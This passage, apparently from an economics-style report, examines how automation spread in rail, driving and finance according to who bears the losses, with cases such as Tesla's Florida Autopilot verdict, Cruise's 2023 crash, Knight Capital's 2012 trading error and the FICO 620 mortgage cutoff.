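Driverless operation has not gone beyond trials on shared main lines. In Europe, one company usually looks after the track while several others run trains on it. An operator that removes its drivers saves on staff but may need the track company to install new signals, and if its train gets stuck, other operators' trains have to wait.

*Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) describes a train that Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented in September 2026. The train prepared itself for service, left the depot and drove to its first station without a driver, watching for obstacles on the way. The partners also worked on common technical requirements, since approval and standards remain barriers even after a train can drive itself. The project set out to automate shunting and parking because drivers are scarce, according to Digitale Schiene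 Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme. The German economics ministry helped pay for it. A single operator may not expect to keep enough of the benefit to pay for such work alone.

European trials tend to remove the driver when the train is empty. In a 2023 Dutch trial, a train without passengers ran a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station. Hamburg's suburban trains can shunt with nobody on board, but a driver rides along when there are passengers, according to Railway Technology. The same company runs the Hamburg trains with and without passengers, so ownership can't explain the difference. The difference supports the safety view, because an empty train has fewer people to hurt.

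Copenhagen plans to go further and make the S-Bane, its open-air suburban network, fully driverless, with a target date of 2033. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) reports that the Danish state railway, DSB, has ordered 226 driverless trains for the network in a deal worth about €3 billion. DSB is the only company that runs trains on the S-Bane, so the network resembles a large metro more than a typical main line.

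Moscow is testing a suburban train with nobody in the cab and one person in a control centre watching up to four trains, according to Sputnik's *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its account of the progress deserves some caution. A version with a driver on board has carried passengers since August 2024.

In China, the automatic system closest to routine use is designed to shunt trains on private sidings, the branch lines that connect mines, ports and factories to the main network. It passed its on-site acceptance test in August 2026, according to *中国通号卡斯柯调车自动驾驶系统通过现场验收测试* (证券时报, 2026), a report in a Chinese financial newspaper. China has also run seven 5,000-ton coal trains in formation, linked by radio instead of couplings (Ramírez, 2026, *China ran seven 5,000-ton coal trains across Inner Mongolia*). This increases the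 capacity of the track but doesn't by itself remove the crews.

### American crews

The large American freight railroads own their trains and most of the track they use, so they have fewer partners to persuade than a European operator. They also want the savings from smaller crews and would get to keep them. But their trains pass through towns, so the public also has a say in how they are crewed.

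Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The American regulator began to consider a minimum crew size. It proposed a rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and adopted one in 2024. Trains must now have at least two crew members by default. A large railroad can use a one-person crew only if the regulator agrees that it would be at least as safe.

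Six railroads and two trade associations sued, and the country's largest rail union joined the case on the regulator's side. On August 11, 2026, the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. Even removing the second person would leave a driver on the train, so unattended trains are unlikely on these lines soon.

The evidence that two-person train crews are safer than one-person crews is disputed. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that when the regulator withdrew its proposal in 2019, it said its accident data did not establish a difference, and that a study commissioned by the railroads reached a similar conclusion. The court that upheld the rule accepted that a second person can catch mistakes and respond to emergencies, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the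 proposal. Unions and worried residents don't receive the railroads' savings from smaller crews, so they have little reason to accept even a small additional risk.

This dispute fits the theory that firms want to deploy early when others would bear part of the harm, and that deployment depends on who can refuse. But the federal rule cannot be the whole explanation, because most trains already had two people before 2024, when there was no federal minimum crew size. Large railroads' union agreements had generally kept a conductor on board. At AutoHaul, Rio dealt with the same problem by talking to workers' groups early and aiming for no job losses. Some older drivers left, and others stayed for shunting and recovery work. A company with one railway and a large saving to share can make such an offer more easily than an industry that negotiates with several unions across a continent.

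The federal rule exempts some trains that load or unload at industrial sites, and the first American company to sell self-propelled rail cars, Intramotev, also started on private land. According to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*, the company's battery-powered cars ran on loops in mines and at plants and mills, where federal rail rules don't apply. In November 2026, Columbia, Missouri, was preparing to use them on a regulated railroad that the city also owns, with help from a $16 million grant.

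## Which kinds of automated driving spread first, and who pays when they crash?

Companies have tried four arrangements for automated driving on public roads. They differ in who has to watch the vehicle and who is held responsible for a crash.

Supervised driver assistance (Level 2) steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. An eyes-off system (Level 3) lets the driver look away under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the system signals. Robotaxis and driverless trucks (Level 4) operate within set areas or conditions and need nobody ready to take over.

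| | Supervised assistance | Eyes-off car | Robotaxi | Driverless truck on public roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early launch | Tesla Autopilot, 2015 | Honda in Japan, 2021; Mercedes in Germany, 2022 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | Aurora in Texas, 2025 |
| Scale | Millions of cars | Very few cars; BMW and Mercedes are withdrawing | At least 3,600 Waymo cars in September 2026 | Small fleets on a few routes |
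| Who gains | Owner (comfort); carmaker (sales and subscriptions) | Owner (free time); carmaker (price of the option) | Robotaxi company (fares); passengers | Trucking firm and developer |
| Who pays for a crash | Driver and insurer; carmaker if a court finds a defect | Usually an insurer first; carmaker if the system is at fault | Robotaxi company and its insurer | Trucking firm or developer, depending on the contract |
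| Who supervises | Driver | Nobody while it is on | Nobody continuously; remote staff help when a car gets stuck | Nobody, or an observer on board |

### Assistance that a driver has to watch

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly every Tesla there with Autopilot, to add more warnings for inattentive drivers. Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), had about 1.1 million customers as of the company's January 2026 results. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility across 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

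Driver-supervised automation has reached far more vehicles than any other kind of automated driving, and it leaves legal responsibility with the driver. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that the driver is responsible for the car at all times, even while the software is steering. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and warns that no Full Self-Driving feature can replace an attentive person.

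If drivers follow that instruction, FSD isn't autonomous, so its success doesn't refute a claim about which uses will first run without human supervision. Its success does show that the easiest arrangement to sell was one where the customer supervises without pay, while the carmaker collects the subscription and seldom has to pay for a crash.

In practice, the line between assisted and autonomous driving is less clear. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, estimates that he relies on the software about 95% of the time. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family. Brian White, a lawyer who handles car crashes, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems would make drivers like her a poor backup for the software. When a driver stops paying attention, the car is in effect driving itself, but the driver is still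 legally responsible for it.

This resembles the view that autonomy spreads first where deployers can shift losses to others, except that the owner who switches the software on also has a lot to lose. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died.

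Tesla blacked out crash descriptions and software versions in its reports to the regulator, calling them confidential business information. That makes it harder for customers to judge how well the software works. In the liability models discussed earlier, this weakens the developer's reason to improve it.

### The Florida verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

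In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot, the first federal jury verdict on such an accident, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla owed about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had already settled. Hardly any motorist could pay the other $86 million or so, so leaving the loss with the driver would in practice leave most of it with the victims.

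The plaintiffs argued that the car should have kept Autopilot from working on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. In court, Tesla blamed McGee alone and said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers."

Business groups supported Tesla on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs had identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. The Chamber warns that carmakers will drop new safety features if offering one exposes them to claims for leaving out others. This worry is reasonable for features that only make a car safer, but less convincing for those that also encourage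 drivers to look away, as the plaintiffs said Autopilot did.

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, Electrek (2026) reports. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned the company over crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in February 2026 she upheld the verdict. Tesla has appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million. A Florida bill that would have limited carmakers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026.

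Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. The same article reports that lawsuits over Autopilot and FSD claim up to $14.5 billion in total. But Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court has broken up a class action by customers who said Tesla misled them about self-driving, and that the customers have asked the full court to reconsider.

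It is hard to find a change in Tesla's cars that clearly resulted from the verdict. Tesla had already begun monitoring drivers with a cabin camera in 2021, and it had added "Supervised" to FSD's name in 2024, after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In January 2026, it stopped including Autopilot as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, but that followed a ruling in the California case and gave customers a reason to subscribe to FSD. So regulators' power over sales seems to have affected the marketing more than the jury did. The jury's award was also less than a day's revenue for Tesla.

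### Cars that let the driver look away

An eyes-off system does the driving for part of a trip, which shifts some of the responsibility away from the driver. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while in control, as long as the driver had used it properly. Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. In the United States, it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and clear weather, below 40 mph and behind another car, according to ArenaEV.

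Carmakers are retreating from automated driving in slow highway traffic, which should have been one of the first successes if technical ease or safety decided the order. A slow queue on a highway has no pedestrians, no junctions and little chance of a fatal collision, and regulators had approved automated driving there. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that Mercedes had dropped Drive Pilot, at least temporarily. BMW is discontinuing its own system, Personal Pilot, and Stellantis shelved one in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

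Poor value for money explains much of this. Personal Pilot cost €6,000 to €7,000 and often switched itself off. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that there wasn't enough demand to make such systems profitable. An owner who paid €6,500 and used the system in slow traffic for 100 hours a year would pay €13 for each hour of looking away from the road over five years. A robotaxi working 12 hours a day, 350 days a year, could carry sensors costing five times as much for about €1.55 an hour over the same period.

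Liability may have contributed to Mercedes's retreat. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists the carmaker's legal responsibility among the reasons, along with the restrictions and customers' reluctance to pay. But it cites no figures, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to costs, limited usefulness and trouble with suppliers.

Still, the arrangement divides gains and losses in a way that should slow autonomy down, if the claim is right. The owner gets free time, while the carmaker gets a single payment and remains exposed for as long as the car is on the road. For the new S-Class, Mercedes has gone back to assistance that the driver must supervise. It is also developing an eyes-off system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, according to WardsAuto.

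Carmakers have been more willing to accept liability where accidents are likely to do less damage, such as in parking rather than motorway driving. In July 2025, BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, promised to cover losses caused by its automatic parking system in China.

### How Britain divides responsibility

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists unclear liability among the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world. Britain has tried to settle liability for self-driving cars in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if a company is its "authorised self-driving entity" and answers for how the car drives.

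The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge this person with speeding or dangerous driving for what the car does while driving itself, but they must still insure the car and take over when the car alerts them to. If the car is meant to travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the trip and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can fine the responsible company or suspend its authorisation, and a company that hides safety information from them commits an offence.

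Under an older law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, so a dispute like the six-year one in Florida would be between the insurer and the manufacturer. The manufacturer's share of the loss depends on whether the insurer can win its claim.

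Tesla's FSD would not qualify as self-driving under the Act, because it needs a driver to monitor it. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could lead drivers to think they needn't pay attention. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed rules. In June 2025, the government set a target of bringing the whole regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services allowed from spring 2026.

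### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In September 2026 it had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Its ten largest local fleets total at least 3,600 cars. Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities.

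Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's calculations from state data (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In China, Baidu reported that its robotaxis had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides in one week in October 2025.

Robotaxis, which drive through crowded cities at all hours, have spread much further than eyes-off cars, which handled slow traffic in good weather. This is the best evidence from driving for the claim. Waymo develops the software, collects the fares and is held responsible for the crashes. If it stops a service for safety reasons, it loses the income. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's. Hubbard thinks the pause is a likely cause of the drop.

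But Waymo doesn't keep all the gains from its service or bear all the losses. In Austin and Atlanta, customers book its cars through Uber, which shares in the business, but Waymo still had more than 500 cars in those two cities. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board, and any congestion those trips cause delays other road users too.

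Robotaxis also still need people. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. These staff are more like the controllers of driverless mine trucks than drivers who watch the road.

Tesla sells driving software and also runs taxis with a version of it, so the two uses can be compared directly. Customers supervise the software in their own cars. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat of each car to monitor the trip, and it only began removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026. Tesla was more willing to pay for supervision when it owned the car and would have to answer for a crash, which again counts against the claim. A former manager has since accused Tesla of overstretching the people who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager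 says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*).

### What one crash cost Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main American competitor until October 2, 2023. That night in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

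California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its employees. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

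The victim reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million, and three government fines added about $2.1 million. Even $12 million is a tiny fraction of what General Motors gave up.

The crash caused only part of the loss. Cruise was already losing billions of dollars, and General Motors said it was leaving the business because expanding in a competitive market would take too much time and money. Some of the punishment was for concealment, and Cruise admitted giving a federal regulator a false report. An honest company might have had its cars back on the road within months.

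Even so, the case doesn't fit an assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption, that a firm never loses more than society does. A robotaxi company can lose more from a crash than everyone else put together, partly because its customers can switch to a competitor, so it has reason to be more careful than society needs. A carmaker that sells supervised assistance has less to lose from a crash, since a single one is unlikely to stop every car it has sold.

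### Did the safest system spread furthest?

The best safety evidence is about Waymo's cars, and most of it comes from the company itself. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the cars' crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates of the rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

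Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the insurer Swiss Re, looked at liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would be expected to cause 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were clearly someone else's fault, so they are a good measure of the losses that reach Waymo.

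Both studies would be stronger if someone without a stake in the result had done them. They also cover too few miles to show how often the cars kill people. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had none in 56.7 million.

More recent figures from California also look good. Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The state counts any contact, however slight. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. The cities and reporting rules differ, so the comparison is rough, but Tesla's cars had the higher rate even though a monitor was on board for most of those miles.

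Supervised assistance has spread furthest, but safety does not explain why. Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD by the end of 2025, while Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. Tesla publishes low crash rates for FSD, but these measure how the software performs with an attentive human, not how it would perform alone.

The safety view fits much better among systems that no driver supervises. Waymo has the strongest safety record and the largest American fleet, while Cruise shut down after a terrible crash. But the effects of safety and ownership are hard to separate. A company that expects to lose its whole business after a bad crash will spend heavily to prevent one, so Waymo's good record may partly result from how much it has to lose.

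### Trucks on public highways

Driverless trucks began running on public highways nearly five years after robotaxis opened to the public in Phoenix. Aurora started regular driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. At first it ran the trucks itself and charged customers for haulage, so the developer was also the operator.

Within weeks, PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said it didn't need the observer for safety. PACCAR had reason to be cautious, since it would get none of the savings on wages and could share the blame for an accident. By October 2025, Aurora's trucks had driven 100,000 miles without anyone at the controls. A year later, Waymo's cars in California were covering that distance about every seven hours.

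Highways have no pedestrians and few junctions, which should have made trucks easier to automate. But trucks are heavy and fast, so they take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash. Safety can therefore explain the delay as well as who bears the risk can. Aurora also faced an American rule that a driver must set out warning triangles when a truck breaks down. Regulators refused an exemption in 2024 and granted a temporary one in 2025.

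### Maps, sensors and permits

Supervised assistance had practical advantages unrelated to who pays for crashes. Tesla's Model Y uses nine cameras, while Waymo's cars carry more types of sensor and work only in areas the company has mapped. A feature that runs on cheap hardware and works on almost any road would probably have sold well under any liability rule.

These costs explain less about where robotaxis have spread. Waymo opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the same day in September 2026. The following month, it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Mapping can hardly still be the main obstacle, though it may have been in 2020. Cheaper hardware can't account for most of the growth either. Waymo had only about 300 of its new, cheaper Ojai vehicles in August (ChinaTechNews,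 2026, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*), so most of its fleet was still older Jaguars.

Permit requirements don't predict where the largest fleets are, either. California requires approval from two state agencies, while Texas long left robotaxi companies largely alone. Yet more than 2,100 of Waymo's cars, well over half of those in the ten largest fleets, are in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Permits affect when a service can start, but California's large market and Waymo's long presence there seem to have mattered more for the service's size.

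The need for permission made a large difference to when supervised assistance reached drivers. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could send an early version of FSD to customers in October 2020 without asking a regulator first. In Europe, a regulator has to approve such a system. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, five and a half years later, and kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. In September 2026, Popa reported that an EU-wide vote was due in October. The driver remained responsible in both places, so a difference in who bears the losses can't explain the delay.

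## Where in finance were machines first allowed to decide alone?

A bank or trading firm records most of its mistakes as amounts of money, so it is easier to see who paid for them than after a car crash. Who bears the loss also varies between very similar financial decisions. For example, a lender can keep a mortgage or sell it to investors, and a bank may have to refund a disputed cash withdrawal in one country but not in another.

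| Use | Early routine use | Scale | Who bears a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on a firm's own account | Late 1980s | By 2010, common estimates gave high-frequency firms half or more of US share trading | The firm; sometimes other traders |
| Blocking card fraud | Early 1990s | One program, Falcon, watches more than two billion cards | Missed fraud: usually the bank. Wrong block: customer and shop |
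| Consumer credit | Mid-1990s for mortgages | Most US mortgage lenders use one of two programs | Bad loan: lender, or whoever bought the loan. Wrong refusal: applicant |
| Investment advice | About 2010 | A small share of the money that advisers manage | The client, unless the adviser broke a duty |

Automated Trading Desk, one of the first firms whose computers traded its own money, opened in South Carolina in 1988. Falcon, which scores each card purchase for signs of fraud as it happens, followed in 1992. Betterment, which invests clients' savings by formula, opened to the public in 2010. The date for credit is the least certain because lenders have used scorecards since the late 1950s, but at first a clerk often added up the points and a manager could overrule the result.

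The order broadly fits the claim, since a firm that trades its own money takes the gains and the losses, while an adviser earns a fee and leaves the client with the market losses. But trading also has plenty of digital data and quick results, so the order alone doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone approving each one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how this system failed.

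In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later, programmers moved the code that counted traded shares and told Power Peg when to stop, and they didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

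From about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling because it no longer counted the shares that had traded.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460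 million.

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the company with $400 million in return for most of the ownership, so the old shareholders bore much of the cost. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and prices moved by over 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

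Much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded with it, so Knight, like Cruise after its robotaxi accident, may have lost more than society did. That should have made Knight very careful, but it wasn't. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

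Bearing the loss doesn't guarantee good supervision. A company's shareholders may lose hundreds of millions because one employee skipped a step that nobody else was responsible for checking. Having people watch wasn't enough either, because Knight's main risk monitor relied on staff to notice a problem and fell behind when trading was heavy.

### The Flash Crash and the market-access rule

On May 6, 2010, more of the harm fell on outsiders. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the American futures regulator, writes that an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

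That rule is dangerous if heavy trading is a sign of panic. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If other computers start passing the contracts to one another and volume rises to 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even if there are few real buyers and the price is falling.

Within minutes, the disruption spread from futures to other markets, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 1,000 points during the day. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* says regulators concluded that high-frequency trading hadn't caused the crash but may have made it worse. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were over 60% away from those just before the plunge. Someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price bore the loss, because the trade stood and the firm that started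 the selling didn't have to compensate them.

Six months later, the SEC adopted the market-access rule. It requires a broker connected directly to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated, including orders from customers who trade through the broker's connection. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that Knight had commissioned, supported the SEC's proposal and warned about poorly capitalized brokers that let electronic traders into the market without enough checks. If such a trader caused a large loss, neither the trader nor the broker might be able to pay, which is the judgment-proof problem.

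The rule lets computers trade without a person's approval, within limits that other computers enforce, and holds the broker responsible for those limits. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the first firm it punished under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large, so the penalty can't have given it much more reason to be careful. The rule is valuable mainly because it requires protection before a loss, including for people whose losses the broker would never have to cover.

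Automated trading made up much of the market before this rule existed. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that it has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds may worsen periods of stress. So when trading firms began using these machines, they didn't bear every loss the machines caused. But unlike developers of driverless cars, they could start without persuading a regulator that the public would be safe.

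### Mortgages that lenders keep and mortgages they sell

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. In securitization, the lender sells the mortgage into a large pool, and investors who buy shares of the pool bear most of that loss. Lenders securitized less than 30% of American subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, in 1995 and over 80% in 2006.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, tested whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. They used the FICO score, a number that summarizes a person's credit history. A borrower who scores 621 is hardly any safer than one who scores 619. But they argued that investors followed a rule of thumb favouring scores of at least 620, so a lender could be more confident of selling the loan to the borrower with 621. If that loan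 was more likely to default, the lender had probably made less effort to learn things the score leaves out, such as how stable the borrower's income was.

The data covered more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little paperwork about income, investors held about twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than those just below, though their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. The average default rate was about 5%. Loans with full paperwork had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no jump in defaults, perhaps because lenders had less left to find out about those borrowers.

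The strict lending laws that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002 and later relaxed provided another test. The laws made investors wary of loans from those states. The jump in defaults shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon after they were relaxed.

Bubb and Kaufman offer a different explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, told lenders to look more closely at applicants with credit scores below 620. They also built the cutoff into the software that most mortgage lenders came to use. An applicant who scores 620 is more likely to get an "approve" from the software, which usually ends the process. One who scores 619 is more likely to get a "refer", after which an employee may ask for more documents or an interview. If this explanation is right, 620 is the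 point where lenders let the software decide alone, whether or not they plan to sell the loan.

Bubb and Kaufman could test this because their data included loans that lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped 3.3 percentage points, from 23.2%, at a credit score of 620, while the share that lenders sold fell 0.6 points. The cutoff also remained in 2008 and 2009, when private securitization had shut down. The Georgia and New Jersey laws restricted risky lending directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans sold.

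Keys and his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets can't have been fully separate. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still found an effect on subprime loans with little paperwork, partly through how quickly lenders could sell them.

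Bubb and Kaufman's argument about 620 is the stronger one. If lenders sold about the same share of loans on both sides of the line, the prospect of a sale can't explain why they checked one side less. Selling loans may still affect checking, though. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found that as investors bought more of the loans, interest rates depended more on facts that are easy to record. A statistical model fitted to earlier loans then predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers whom a lender would have needed to know well. So software that was accurate while lenders asked questions could become less accurate once they stopped.

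Bubb and Kaufman's model of the cutoff helps explain why. Suppose a check costs *c* per dollar lent and identifies a fraction *s* of the borrowers who would repay nothing. If a borrower will repay with probability *x*, the check saves an average of (1 − *x*)*s* per dollar lent, so it is worthwhile when *x* is below 1 − *c*/*s*. If the check costs half a cent per dollar and identifies 10% of future defaulters, the lender checks everyone who is less than 95% likely to repay and lets the software approve the rest.

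If the lender in the example sells its loans and bears only half of the loss from a default, it stops checking at 90%. If it bears 5%, it checks nobody. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally requires sellers of mortgage pools to keep a 5% stake, which is too small to make the lender in this example check anyone. In practice, buyers can also audit loans, return bad ones or stop doing business with a careless lender.

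In the model, the seller gives up human review sooner, which supports the loss-shedding view. But evidence from the mortgage market doesn't strongly support either view, because lenders used the same software for loans they kept and loans they sold, and adopted it for both at about the same time.

### The harm of a wrong refusal

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software could approve an applicant without human review, but it did not reject anyone, and a person normally considered the remaining applications. This division fits the claim about who bears the risk, because a wrong approval harms the lender or the investors, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. Lenders also had a commercial reason to have a person review the doubtful cases, since the reviewer might find a good customer among them.

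Suppose a loan would earn a lender $1,000 and save the applicant $6,000 compared with the next-best source of credit. If the lender wrongly refuses, it loses $1,000 and ignores the applicant's $6,000 loss. It also never discovers the mistake, because a rejected applicant can't show that they would have repaid the loan. So a lender can have excellent data on its bad approvals and almost none on its bad refusals.

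Lawmakers have tried to protect these applicants. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Colorado's new law, described earlier, also covers lending.

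### Disputed withdrawals and blocked cards

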